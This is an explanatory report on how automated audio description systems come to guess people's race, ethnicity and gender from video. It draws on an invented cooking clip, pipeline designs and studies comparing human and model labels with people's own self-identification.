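# Avoiding unfounded inferences about race, ethnicity and gender when AI systems describe people in video

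## How automated video description works and where identity guesses enter

Audio description is narration of what is visible in a video, usually spoken in the gaps between dialogue. It covers actions, settings, facial expressions, clothing and any text on the screen. Its main audience is blind and low-vision viewers, but *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026) also lists older adults, children, and people with ADHD or autism as users. The first continuing service started in Washington, D.C. in 1981, mainly for theatregoers, according to the *Description Key*, the guidelines of DCMP, an American library of accessible educational media. It reached television in the late 1980s and cinemas in 1997.

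A human describer watches the whole programme, marks the pauses and writes lines short enough to fit them. A narrator then records the script, or software reads it aloud. When the pauses are too short, some players stop the video while the narration runs, which is called extended description.

In *Bridging the accessibility gap?*, Braun (2025) rated the traditional audio description workflow high in quality but slow and costly, at a time when more video and broader legislation are raising demand. To meet the middle level (AA) of the World Wide Web Consortium's accessibility guidelines, all prerecorded video with sound needs audio description, according to the consortium's *Description of Visual Information*. British broadcasters must describe at least 10% of their output, and the largest have promised 20%. The Media Act will extend duties to streaming services in the UK, but the Royal National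 Institute of Blind People reported at the end of 2025 that none had yet come into force. Most video uploaded to YouTube or TikTok has no description at all.

AI now writes some video descriptions. YouDescribe (2026), a platform where volunteers describe YouTube videos, began offering its volunteers AI-assisted draft scripts in May. Tape Territory, a vendor, states in *Audio description and closed captioning, from $6.50/min* that AI writes every line of its descriptions and a person reviews them before release. For RNIB's *Exploring AI-generated audio description*, University of Surrey researchers compared three AI models with professional describers on more than 160 short segments of BBC factual programmes. The models wrote fluently but often misidentified people. Blind and partially sighted participants welcomed AI description if it meant more described television, and all of them wanted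 a human to check it.

### Terms, and an example clip

Many words for describing people refer to things a camera does not record. Race is a social category based partly on appearance and partly on ancestry, and racial categories differ between countries. Ethnicity is membership of a group with a shared ancestry, culture, language or history. "Hispanic" usually counts as an ethnicity, since Hispanic people may be of any race. Sex refers to bodily characteristics such as chromosomes and reproductive anatomy. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither, while gender expression is how the person presents through hair, clothes, voice and manner. Of these, a video directly shows only gender expression.

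A visible trait is something the picture shows directly, such as skin tone, hair, build or clothing. An identity claim is any word in a description that assigns a person a race, ethnicity or gender, including everyday words like "man", "woman", "he" and "she". A fact about identity is established when something other than looks supports it: the person's own statement, dialogue, on-screen text, the script or a reliable public record. An identity claim is unsupported if no established fact backs it, even if it happens to be true. Misgendering is getting someone's gender wrong. Omission is the error of leaving out an established identity fact that matters to the video.

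In an invented clip, a person with cropped grey hair and brown skin chops chillies. At second 25 a caption reads "Dr Ana Ruiz", and at second 32 a colleague says "she learned this in Oaxaca", which is in southern Mexico. An automated system's first draft for the opening shot reads "A Hispanic man chops chillies".

The picture supports three of those five words. "A" is correct because one person is at work. "Chops" describes a movement that would be visible across several consecutive frames, and "chillies" is safe if the image is sharp enough to tell them from other peppers.

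"Man" is a claim about identity. It is probably based on the haircut, but a haircut does not establish anyone's gender. Half a minute in, the colleague contradicts it by calling Ruiz "she." The colleague could be mistaken, but someone who works with Ruiz is a much better source for Ruiz's gender than a haircut is.

"Hispanic" is harder to judge because the rest of the clip seems to support it. The word may well be accurate, but the clip doesn't establish the cook's ethnicity at second 1 or by second 40. The caption gives only her name and title, and the remark only where she learned the dish. Ruiz is a Spanish surname and Oaxaca is in Mexico, but people take surnames by marriage, Spanish surnames are common in the Philippines, and anyone can learn a recipe on a trip. The draft also leaves out the cook's cropped grey hair and brown skin, the two things about her that the picture does show.

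### The pipeline, step by step

Systems differ in their details and the order of their steps, but two recent ones are documented well enough to follow. *DescribePro* (Cheema, Elahimanesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool in which AI drafts descriptions and human describers edit them. Rios and colleagues adapted an existing research pipeline to German and Italian films and had professional describers mark its errors. Both teams used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, but how evidence passes from one step to the next does not depend on the model.

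The system first selects frames from the video, because sending every frame to the multimodal model would be wasteful. A multimodal model takes images, video or sound as well as text, and answers in text. DescribePro keeps one frame every two seconds, or one in 48 for film shot at the usual 24 frames per second. These stills show hair, skin, build, clothing and setting, but they carry no sound, so the cook's voice and the colleague's remark are lost. They can also show on-screen text, though a caption that appears for less than two seconds can be missed. The frames for the opening line come from the start of the clip, before any caption appears.

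The next inputs are the transcript and the metadata, which contain most of the established facts about a person. Speech recognition yields names, pronouns and things people say about themselves, and a title or cast list may supply more. Not every system uses this information for wording. DescribePro analyses the soundtrack to find gaps for narration, but Cheema and colleagues list the model's inputs as the frames, the prompt and the earlier descriptions. In such a design, the colleague's remark at second 32 would affect when the narration plays but not the choice between "he" and "she". Other pipelines do pass the words to the model. *ADx3* (Do, Barajas and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that gives the model each scene's transcript and the video's title and summary. Even then, the transcript doesn't show that "she" refers to the person at the chopping board, and with two people in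 the kitchen the system still has to match the pronoun to the right one. Scene boundaries also matter, because if the picture cuts at second 20, a scene-by-scene system drafts the first line without the caption or the remark.

For films with professional casts, a system can replace a character's description with their name. The pipeline that Rios and colleagues used does this by matching faces on screen to actors' headshots from the film database IMDb. This method can't identify a cook who has no headshot on file, and a name alone doesn't indicate a person's race or gender.

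The prompt then combines the frames with instructions and whatever context the system has kept, and the guess usually enters when the model generates a sentence from them. Multimodal models learn from enormous numbers of pictures paired with human-written text, which routinely calls people men and women. English also encourages guessing, since a sentence about someone needs a noun and the next sentence usually needs a pronoun. Rios and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes used female pronouns for male characters with long hair, the reverse of the error in the chilli draft. In the German samples, the annotator tagged 35 wrong pronouns. Each lowered a description's rating by an average of 0.88 stars out of five, compared with 1.73 for a wrongly described action. Those figures come from one annotator and do not separate guesses about gender from grammatical errors.

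Instructions can discourage identity guesses or encourage them. DescribePro's prompt contains 42 guidelines that an earlier project, VideoA11y, had tested, and one of them prohibits assumptions about racial, ethnic or gender identity that the plot has not confirmed. But describers also want descriptions to be specific. The error scheme that Rios and colleagues used lists "a person in a shirt" as too vague to be useful, which is a fair criticism when a listener has to follow several characters. Professionals mostly avoid the problem by using names. In the German scripts, human describers used about 11 names of people, places and the like per 100 words and fewer than one generic word, such as "man", "woman" or "person". GPT-4o used about nine names and nearly three generic words. When a system misses a character's name, it has to use a noun instead, and that noun is often gendered.

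After drafting a description, the system shortens it to fit the available pause. At an ordinary speaking pace of around two and a half words a second, a two-second pause holds five words. "A Hispanic man chops chillies" fits, but "A person with cropped grey hair and brown skin chops chillies" is eleven words. Because identity labels are short, trimming to a word limit favours keeping the label and cutting the traits. In Do and colleagues' example from a *Star Wars* trailer, the long draft describes a young woman with brown hair tied back, while the concise version drops the age and hair but keeps "woman". A description can still fit the pause without guessing identity, since "A person chops chillies" is only four words.

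Condensing the draft can also remove its expressions of uncertainty. In the pipeline Rios and colleagues tested, a general-purpose language model condenses the draft from text alone. If the longer draft said that the cook "appears to be" a man, the model could easily cut those words to save space, and it has no picture to check the shorter version against.

To decide when to play a description, DescribePro searches the video in 15-second stretches for moments where silence, absence of speech and a change of scene coincide. W3C advises playing a description at the same time as the visual content or just before it, never after. This makes sense for following action, but the first line about the cook will normally play about twenty seconds before the caption shows her name.

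Finally, software reads the text aloud. When RNIB played listeners description in synthetic voices without telling them, in most cases they did not recognise the voices as synthetic. A smooth voice says "Hispanic" with the same assurance as "chillies", so listeners cannot tell from the delivery what the picture showed and what the model filled in. Sighted people can check by looking at the screen. RNIB's *Audio is King*, a study of described television as something to listen to, notes that a blind viewer may have no equivalent way to get the visual information.

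Human review can catch some of these errors. An editor who plays the clip through will probably correct "man", because the colleague says "she". "Hispanic" is much more likely to survive, since nothing in the clip contradicts it and the surname seems to confirm it. One professional describer who tried DescribePro worried about such errors in general, saying it is hard to keep track of what is in a text you didn't write yourself.

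### What video adds to the problem

A system captioning a photograph has all its evidence before it writes, but in a video the evidence arrives over time. For the first 24 seconds of the chilli clip, a system has only the cook's looks to go on. It gets a name at second 25 and a pronoun at second 32. Whether an identity claim is supported therefore depends on when it appears in the narration. Using "she" at second 10 would have been a guess, though a correct one, whereas by second 40 the clip supports it.

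For recorded video, this is largely a design choice, because the whole file exists before the narration starts and a system can go through all of it before writing the first line. DCMP expects human describers to do the same and become completely familiar with a programme before describing it. A describer who has done so can call the cook Dr Ana Ruiz from the start, or withhold the name until the caption appears if the film deliberately delays revealing it. Systems that describe a recording as they go through it give up this option, which systems describing live broadcasts never have.

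An identity guess can also carry over into later descriptions. DescribePro includes its earlier descriptions in the prompt for each later batch of frames, to supply context and avoid repetition, and another of its guidelines is to keep wording and character qualities consistent throughout. Both are good practice, but if the first description uses the word "man", every later prompt contains that word along with an instruction to be consistent. A narrator may refer to the central figure of a ten-minute film dozens of times, so an early mistake could be repeated often. Cheema and colleagues did not measure how often such mistakes persist, so the size of the effect is unknown. Without the earlier text, the system might describe the same cook as a man in one shot and a woman in the next, because lighting and camera angle change.

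A late correction does not fully undo an early guess either. DCMP advises identifying people by an "obvious" attribute until the programme names them, so listeners expect the switch from description to name and rely on the two matching. Suppose the narration opens with "A Hispanic man chops chillies" and reads out "Dr Ana Ruiz" at second 25, and the colleague says "she" seven seconds later. Sighted viewers have watched one cook throughout, but a listener could reasonably conclude that there are two people, a man at the chopping board and a woman doctor who has been to Oaxaca.

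## Why appearance does not establish race, ethnicity or gender

The draft line about the cook presents "man" and "Hispanic" as if the camera had recorded them the way it recorded the chopping. Whether someone is Hispanic, Black or a woman depends on some mix of ancestry, culture, social convention and the person's own understanding of who they are. Appearance often matches these things, but not always. A description that names one of these categories based on appearance therefore presents a guess as an observation.

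### From looks to category

Ethnicity is the simplest case. If Ana Ruiz had paler skin or longer hair, that would not change whether she is Hispanic.

The rules for assigning race can conflict even within one country. In *An outside view*, Porter, Liebler and Noon (2015) describe two conflicting American customs. The "one-drop rule" counts a person with any African ancestry as Black, while outsiders often treat a person with both American Indian and white ancestors as white. Tribal nations also have their own citizenship rules, and a person's appearance doesn't show whether they are enrolled.

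A face carries some information about ancestry. *Estimating Genetic Ancestry Proportions from Faces* compared observers' guesses, made from photographs, of how much Native American ancestry people had with genetic estimates. The guesses were only about 4 percentage points too high on average. But they depended partly on who was guessing, with white observers overestimating by 5.6 points and Native American observers underestimating by 1.7.

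Keyes (2018) argues in *The Misgendering Machines* that self-knowledge comes first in defining a person's gender, and cites transgender people as proof, since their gender differs from the one others assigned them. On this view, a system that reads gender from a face is assigning something only the person can report, rather than doing a hard task badly. For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people about such systems, and the participants also raised practical problems. Make-up, hormones and surgery change how a person looks, but not everyone can get them, and none of them changes the width of a person's wrists.

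Appearance doesn't establish gender even if, as some people argue, self-knowledge doesn't settle it. If being a woman is a matter of chromosomes and anatomy, a describer still has to infer both from a clothed person at a chopping board. The opening shot also doesn't show how the cook lives and is treated by others, which a describer would need to know if gender is a matter of social role. A guess from looks would be safe only if a person's gender or race were whatever onlookers take it to be, and even then the describer would have to say which onlookers, because they disagree.

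A practical way to tell the two kinds of statement apart is to ask whether a second describer could check them against the frame. That person could check "brown skin", but could only say whether they would also have guessed "Hispanic".

Much of the research behind face-analysis software overlooked this distinction. Keyes read 58 papers, published between 1995 and 2017, on software that assigns a gender to a face. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having exactly two values, 72.4% as something that cannot change, and 60.3% as based on the body. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected a picture tagged as female showed "a man in a wig". Keyes points out that they never considered that the person might be transgender.

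The labels in the underlying data have the same weakness. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, examined the documentation of 92 image databases. In 33 of them, every picture had a gender label, and in 15 of those, every picture also had a race label. The creators explained the source of the race labels, or how they applied them, for only 6 of the 15 databases. They did the same for the gender labels in only 4 of the 33, though they wrote at length about lighting and camera angles. One database had only two racial categories, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". The team behind another, built from public records, found 33 people whose recorded race differed between records. They settled some cases by majority and some by looking at the photographs together, and marked people "Other" when they couldn't guess.

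When developers test software against labels like these, a high score shows that the software agrees with the annotators, not that either is right about the person. The link to video description is indirect, because today's multimodal models learn mostly from captioned pictures instead of face databases. But people who caption strangers' photographs often have only the photograph to go on. One database, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, avoided part of the problem by recording skin type instead of race, on the ground that racial labels are unstable and annotators can see skin type.

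### How often human observers get it wrong

People practice reading faces throughout their lives. Several groups of researchers have compared how observers classify people's race, ethnicity or gender with how those people describe themselves.

In *Shades of Race*, Feliciano (2016) had 29 American undergraduates label the race of 4,676 members of the dating site Match.com from their photographs. The daters had chosen one or more racial categories in their profiles, which the students were not supposed to read. At least seven students judged each dater, and Feliciano counted a label if at least 60% of them agreed on it. In *What is socially constructed about race?*, Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026) showed portraits from an American face database to 80 students in Japan, Sweden and the United States. *Socially-assigned race and health*, a review of research on perceived race, includes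 an American survey in which respondents gave their own race and said how other people usually classify them in daily life.

How often the observers' label matched the person's own:

| Observers | White | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| US students, dating photographs (Feliciano) | 93% | 98% | 81% |
| US students, portraits (Osanami Törngren and colleagues) | 93% | 81% | 52% |
| Swedish students, same portraits | 97% | 78% | 47% |
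| Japanese students, same portraits | 96% | 55% | 33% |
| People in daily life, as respondents report it (*Socially-assigned race and health*) | 98% | 96% | 63% |

American observers are nearly always right about people who call themselves white, and usually right about people who call themselves Black. They do much worse with Latino people, and worse still with American Indians. In the survey of daily life, 47.6% of American Indians said that others usually take them for white. The US Department of Veterans Affairs replaced observers' race entries with veterans' own answers. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* reports that observers had recorded 58.2% of American Indian and Alaska Native veterans as White.

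Death certificates are an extreme case because the person described can no longer object. *Challenges with misclassification of American Indian/Alaska Native race and Hispanic ethnicity* describes how funeral directors in North Carolina fill in the race box, often from skin colour, hair and facial features. In informal conversations, directors suggested that they write "American Indian" only when there is an obvious sign of tribal membership. They may record an American Indian with a Hispanic-sounding surname as Hispanic and white. An AI system makes the same inference if it describes a cook in a video as Hispanic because the caption reads "Ruiz".

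Observers usually see people with more than one racial identity as having only one. In Feliciano's sample, the students saw 59% of daters who identified as both Black and white as Black only, and 74% of those who identified as both Black and Latino. Of the daters who identified as white and Latino, the students saw 48% as Latino and 22% as white, and they either disagreed or chose something else for the remaining 30%. The form had no box for "multiracial", so students had to pick "other" and write it in, which probably pushed some of them towards a single label. A video description with room for only one adjective creates much the same pressure.

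The students relied mainly on skin colour. Dark skin raised the chance that they would see a dater as Black by 76 percentage points compared with light skin, far more than nose or lip shape did. Skin colour also misled them. Feliciano's statistical model gave a self-identified white dater with medium skin only a 63% chance of being seen as white. This matters for video in particular, because the skin tone on screen changes with the lighting, exposure and camera.

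How people label a face also depends on where they live. The Swedish students labelled Latino faces Middle Eastern 42.1% of the time, and the Japanese students labelled Black faces Latino 22.5% of the time. Osanami Törngren and colleagues connect this with the minorities each group is likely to have met, Syrians and Iraqis in Sweden and Brazilians in Japan. The exact rates deserve some caution because the groups were small, with only 21 students in the United States and 22 in Japan, and because the options included "Middle Eastern" and "Mixed", which none of the people pictured had chosen for themselves. But the researchers had picked faces that American raters considered typical of their group, which should have made the task easier than it is with people in an ordinary video.

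Even people who know someone can misreport that person's race. When an American household doesn't answer the census, an official may ask a neighbour or building manager instead. Porter and colleagues compared these stand-ins' descriptions of 3.7 million people in either the 2000 or 2010 census with the households' own answers in the other. About 90% matched, but matches were much less common for American Indians, Pacific Islanders and multiracial people. Some of the mismatches are not mistakes, because people change their own answers over ten years. But the wrong answers tended to fit the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, and stand-ins tended to describe children as multiracial and old people as having one race, whether or not this was correct. The stand-ins seem to have guessed from the surroundings when they didn't know, much as an AI system might guess a person's ethnicity from chillies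 and a mention of Oaxaca.

Observers can agree about a person's race or ethnicity and still be wrong. In *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics*, when one observer judged a person to be African American or European American, a second observer agreed about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for Native Americans. But an average of 77% of Feliciano's students agreed that a dater who identified as Black and Latino was just Black, missing the Latino part of the dater's identity.

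On gender, Keyes draws on sociologists who found that people decide whether a stranger is a man or a woman by posture, dress and voice, and afterwards justify the decision by pointing to the body. Posture, dress and voice are also gender expression, and the person being described may have chosen their clothes and manner for a role, a job or the weather.

### What a high accuracy score hides

Most guesses about the gender of people on screen will be correct, and in the United States so will most guesses that someone is white or Black. It is fair to ask why a describer shouldn't rely on these guesses.

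Suppose a hypothetical system labels the gender of 1,000 people. Of these, 980 look the way the system's training data would suggest for their gender, and it labels 99% of them correctly. The other 20 do not, and it labels only 30% of them correctly. That is about 970 correct labels in the first group and 6 in the second, for an overall accuracy of 97.6%. Yet the system mislabels 14 of the 20 people in the second group, who make up 2% of the total but receive nearly 60% of the wrong labels.

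The small group has little effect on the overall score. The system would score 97.0% if it got all 20 wrong and 99.0% if it got all 20 right. A developer could add half a percentage point to the overall score by raising accuracy in the large group from 99% to 99.5%, or by raising it in the small group from 30% to about 55%.

The Veterans Affairs figures show the same thing with real people. Observers recorded 735,301 people as White, and 96.9% of them described themselves the same way, so anyone auditing those entries would have found them reliable. But the entries included 2,013 American Indians and Alaska Natives, who made up only 0.27% of the "White" entries but more than half of all the American Indian and Alaska Native people in the comparison.

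A system also can't make an exception for the 20 people its usual cues would get wrong, because the picture doesn't show who they are. A describer who decides to guess has to guess about everyone, knowing roughly which groups the errors will affect. Keyes considers the defence that transgender people are few and every algorithm has some acceptable error rate, and answers that an error rate which falls disproportionately on one population is discrimination. These people also face the same error elsewhere, from official forms to public toilets.

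The odds are still relevant. People act on 98% probabilities all the time, and "chillies" is also a guess, since the cook might be slicing small red peppers. But mistaking peppers for chillies hurts nobody, while wrongly calling the cook a man can hurt her. The describer can easily avoid that mistake by writing "a person", "the cook" or, once it has been given in the film, her name. Going with the odds would be the best policy if a describer had to choose between "man" and "woman" for every figure on screen, but English seldom requires that choice.

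### Who is harmed, and how

An identity guess can do several kinds of damage, and only some of them depend on the guess being wrong.

Keyes cites research that links misgendering to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of being stigmatised. A person misgendered in a video description also has no chance to object. Ruiz can correct a colleague who calls her "he", but she may never find out that a description track does so, and each new listener will hear the same error. Most of the people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed expected misgendering by a machine to feel worse than misgendering by a person, though three thought it would feel better because they could blame it on a stupid machine.

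A system can stereotype people even when its labels are true. If it writes "Hispanic" when a brown-skinned cook handles chillies but not when a brown-skinned surgeon operates, each label may be correct, but a regular listener will still get a narrow idea of what Hispanic people do. The wording may add to this. Fryer (2023), in *Erasure or over-exposure?*, cites a psychological account of stigma according to which calling someone "a redhead" makes them seem a different kind of person, whereas saying that they have red hair mentions one thing about them. "A Hispanic" and "a person with brown skin" differ in the same way.

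A correct guess can expose something a person keeps private. Suppose a transgender woman appears in a cooking video and her employer doesn't know that she is transgender. If an AI system guesses this from her build or voice and includes it in a description, it reveals it to her employer and everyone else who reads the description. One of the people Hamidi and colleagues spoke to feared losing work or being attacked after being outed in this way. Revealing ethnicity can be just as dangerous. Scheuerman and colleagues note that the authorities in China use facial analysis trained to pick out people who look Uyghur. Written descriptions that state ethnicity would allow a cruder version of this through text search. Better models would reduce misgendering but make exposure worse, because more of their guesses would be correct.

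A wrong guess also harms the listener, who is left with a false belief they cannot check against the screen. If a blind viewer repeats the guess to a sighted friend, mentioning "the man with the chillies", the blind viewer looks inattentive. Fryer reports that some users of audio description already ask how far they can trust a description when sight is so subjective. A listener who catches one bad guess has reason to question the rest of the track, including the accurate parts.

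### "Sighted viewers see it anyway"

The most serious objection to omitting apparent race and gender comes from the field of audio description. Sighted viewers instantly register both for everyone on screen, directors cast with them in mind, and stories depend on them. If a description leaves them out, blind viewers get less of the film than sighted viewers do.

Fryer gives this argument considerable weight. Telling characters apart is essential to following a story, and describers who avoid mentioning difference for fear of causing offence erase it. Her example is a 2010 staging of the musical *Oklahoma!* in Washington with a multiracial cast. The casting made a political point about whose voices count as American, which a listener who didn't know about the casting would have missed. Dicapta's *Embracing Diversity in Audio Description* (2024), a white paper from a company that produces audio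 description, states more bluntly that "what is not described does not exist for the viewer". Dicapta used to advise describers in its own guidelines to mention race only when the context called for it, and the company now thinks this left people out.

The objection is right that perceived race is part of what happens on screen. Porter and colleagues observe that most discrimination probably depends on what other people assume a person's race to be, not on what the person says it is. A film about racism is largely about such assumptions, and a description that hid them would make the film impossible to understand.

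Sighted viewers may assume a person's race, ethnicity or gender from appearance, but that doesn't justify a narrator stating the assumption as fact. They can see the person's face, skin tone, haircut and way of moving, so they can change their minds. A listener who hears "a Hispanic man" gets somebody else's conclusion without the evidence. Viewers can also reach different conclusions, as when students in Malmö and Tokyo assigned the same portraits to different groups.

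Describing visible traits, as in "a person with cropped grey hair and brown skin", gives blind viewers something closer to what sighted viewers have. They can draw the same inference a sighted viewer might, or draw none. Dicapta similarly says that a describer can convey race by describing physical attributes, but that naming an ethnicity is the describer's own cultural interpretation. This approach only works if the describer mentions skin tone for pale people too, because otherwise "brown skin" becomes a racial label.

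Describing physical traits instead of naming a race takes more words, and skin tone alone doesn't convey everything a sighted viewer notices. In Feliciano's results, light skin combined with full lips and tightly coiled hair led most observers to answer "mixed" or to disagree, but a narrator doesn't have time to list all those traits between two lines of dialogue. Someone blind from birth may also know what people mean by "Black" far better than they know what "dark brown" looks like.

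When the story depends on how characters see each other, the narrator can describe what they do. In a shop scene, "The guard passes two pale-skinned shoppers and trails a man with dark skin" would convey the point, provided the film has established that the third shopper is a man. If the guard then uses a racial slur, the listener hears which group the guard thinks the man belongs to, but the slur doesn't establish that the guard is right. In a film about a Black woman who passes as white, the plot depends on other characters misjudging her race. A narrator who called her white would repeat their mistake, and calling her Black in the first scene would give away her secret.

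For new productions, the describer can often ask. Fryer suggests letting performers choose the words used to describe them, or even record the descriptions themselves, and Dicapta asks producers to fill in a form about each character. Their answers establish what the describer would otherwise have to guess, although in fiction the describer needs the character's identity, which may differ from the actor's. Asking is no help with an old newsreel or a stranger's upload. In those cases, some blind viewers will get "a woman with light brown skin" or "a person with light brown skin" where a sighted friend would have said something more definite and possibly correct.

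## Tests of how accurately models label race and gender

Researchers usually test how accurately a model labels gender or race by giving it a picture of a person, asking for the person's gender or race, and comparing the answer with an existing label. In recent tests, accuracy for gender often exceeds 95%, while accuracy for race ranges from 99% for some groups to zero for others. The meaning of these scores depends on who supplied the labels. Sometimes the person in the picture did, but more often paid strangers chose the label by looking at the same photograph. Nearly all the tests use still images rather than video.

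### Commercial gender classifiers

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that labelled faces male or female. It used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, 1,270 photographs of politicians from three African and three Nordic countries. The services' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Skin colour alone doesn't explain the gap, because one of the services did best on darker-skinned men, as *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) points out. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. Averaging the results by skin colour and by gender separately would have partly hidden this.

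*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) compared gender labels from four services, run by Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft, with how people described themselves. The study used 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that the posters had used. Each photograph clearly showed a single face, so the conditions were close to ideal.

| Poster's hashtag | Correct, average of four services | Lowest and highest service |
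|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1% to 100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4% to 99.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4% to 94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7% to 76.0% |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0% | 0% |

The zeros occurred because the services could answer only "male" or "female". The services were right about half the time across all seven groups, though few ordinary collections of pictures would contain so many transgender and non-binary people. Hashtags are also imperfect labels, because some posters used several and some of the people under #man and #woman may be transgender.

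The services also missed evidence that a careful describer would use. One agender person (someone with no gender) wore a T-shirt reading "not cis", meaning that their gender does not match the one they were assigned at birth. Three services labelled this person male and Amazon's labelled them female. A genderqueer person wrote in a caption that readers should not use "girl" or "she", and every service labelled them female. In a video, the shirt's wording would count as on-screen text and the caption as metadata, so a description system could use both.

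Some services attach a confidence score to each label, but the scores don't reliably identify mistakes. Clarifai's service gave a score of 0.951 when it misclassified a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket, but only 0.500002, close to chance, when it correctly labelled another young woman female. A developer who discarded low-confidence labels would have kept only the wrong one. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), the researchers wanted companies to replace gender labels with more specific labels for visible traits, such as "long hair" or "make-up".

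### Who supplied the FairFace labels

Many researchers use FairFace to test how accurately models label race. It contains 108,501 faces sorted into seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) assembled it, mainly from Flickr, because earlier collections were overwhelmingly white.

Kärkkäinen and Joo got their labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and not from the people in the photographs. Three workers judged each face, and a label was kept if two of them agreed. If all three disagreed, another three judged the face, and if they also disagreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the picture. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the faces on which the model and the workers differed.

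This procedure makes the labels more consistent but removes some of the faces that people find hardest to classify. The seven groups also include no option for people of more than one race, and Kärkkäinen and Joo dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few examples. People in these omitted groups are among those whom human observers most often misjudge.

Kärkkäinen and Joo also treated Latino as a race "which can be judged from the facial appearance". Yet the American students in the study by Osanami Törngren and colleagues often failed to recognise people who called themselves Latino. A model that answers "white" for a face labelled Latino in FairFace may be right about the person. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) uses "black-annotated" instead of "Black" to acknowledge that such labels may be wrong. The practice of using strangers'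 votes continues in *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a newer benchmark for which 66 paid annotators labelled race and gender, again by majority vote.

### How multimodal models score on FairFace

Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, gave nine multimodal models about 2,000 FairFace pictures, with equal numbers for each combination of race and gender. Six were diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and fill in its words over several steps in any order. The other three write from left to right, as most chatbots do. The gender question required a one-word answer, "male" or "female". The race question listed the seven FairFace groups as lettered options, so random guessing would score about 14%. Neither question allowed "can't tell" as an answer.

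Each model saw every person twice, once in a tight crop around the face and once in a looser crop that showed some of the surroundings. These are the percentages of answers from the three left-to-right models that matched FairFace's labels, with the tight crop first:

| | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 96 → 96 | 93 → 97 | 94 → 97 |
| Race, all groups | 56 → 60 | 63 → 68 | 62 → 69 |
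| East Asian | 99 → 96 | 89 → 87 | 91 → 92 |
| Black | 89 → 84 | 88 → 87 | 93 → 90 |
| White | 80 → 62 | 87 → 84 | 82 → 80 |
| Indian | 73 → 75 | 71 → 76 | 52 → 70 |
| Latino | 24 → 52 | 21 → 39 | 50 → 54 |
| Middle Eastern | 22 → 33 | 49 → 54 | 45 → 58 |
| Southeast Asian | 8 → 20 | 36 → 51 | 19 → 42 |

All three models are small and openly available, and LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so the strongest commercial models may well score higher. But as with human observers, agreement was high for Black and White faces and low for Latino ones. LLaVA labelled 73% of the Southeast Asian faces as East Asian and 45% of the Middle Eastern faces as White.

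A high score for one group can also be misleading. LaViDa-Dream, one of the diffusion models, matched the label on 98% of East Asian faces in the tight crop. It also answered "East Asian" for 84% of Southeast Asian faces, 63% of Latino, 44% of Middle Eastern, 40% of Indian, 34% of White and 11% of Black faces. Since the groups were the same size, only about 26% of the faces it called East Asian were labeled that way in the dataset. That figure is more relevant to a listener, who hears the model's answer without knowing the person's group.

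Atabuzzaman and Thomas acknowledge that some disagreement is bound to come from doubtful labels, but they argue that the labels can't account for all of it because models make different mistakes on the same pictures. LaViDa-LLaDA has the same training pipeline and image-processing component as LaViDa-Dream but a different language model, and it most often called Latino faces Indian or White instead of East Asian.

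### Why the crop matters

Both crops show the same people and have the same FairFace labels. With the wider crop, LLaVA's agreement with those labels rose from 24% to 52% for Latino faces but fell from 80% to 62% for White faces. The model may have become better at recognising Latino people, or just more likely to answer "Latino". For LLaDA-V, a diffusion model, agreement rose from 45% to 81% for East Asian faces, and the share of women it labelled female rose from 73% to 97%.

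The looser crop can add hair, clothes and other people as well as the setting, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Hair and clothes are at least part of how a person looks, but if a street or a kitchen changes the label, the model is inferring race from where the person is standing.

The framing in a video changes from shot to shot, so a system could label the same cook white in a close-up and Latino in a wide shot of the kitchen.

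Other tests report much higher agreement on race, partly because the task is easier. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports about 90% for a specialised classifier trained on FairFace, after merging its seven groups into four. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 95.7% for the same classifier, also with four groups, after dropping Latino and Middle Eastern because classifiers confuse them with others. That test used faces made by an image generator from prompts that specified race and gender, and it treated the label in the prompt as correct. The score therefore measures how well the classifier recognises the way the generator depicts, say, a Black woman.

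Classifiers can also agree because of stereotypes. Khan and Fu (2021) compared several classifiers trained on datasets meant to be fair. Among people an annotator had labelled White, the classifiers were most likely to agree about the race of those who were blond.

### When the picture doesn't show gender

FairFace pictures show faces, but videos often show people from behind, far away or in protective gear. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) used an image generator to draw faceless or obscured figures at work in 15 occupations, with 60 pictures for each. A person checked all the pictures and removed any with visible signs of gender. These figures have no correct gender label, so any gendered word for them is unsupported.

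When the researchers asked four open models to "Describe what this person is doing", three avoided gender almost every time. The fourth, LLaVA-1.6, called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners male. The neutral phrase "this person" in the prompt may have helped the other three avoid gender.

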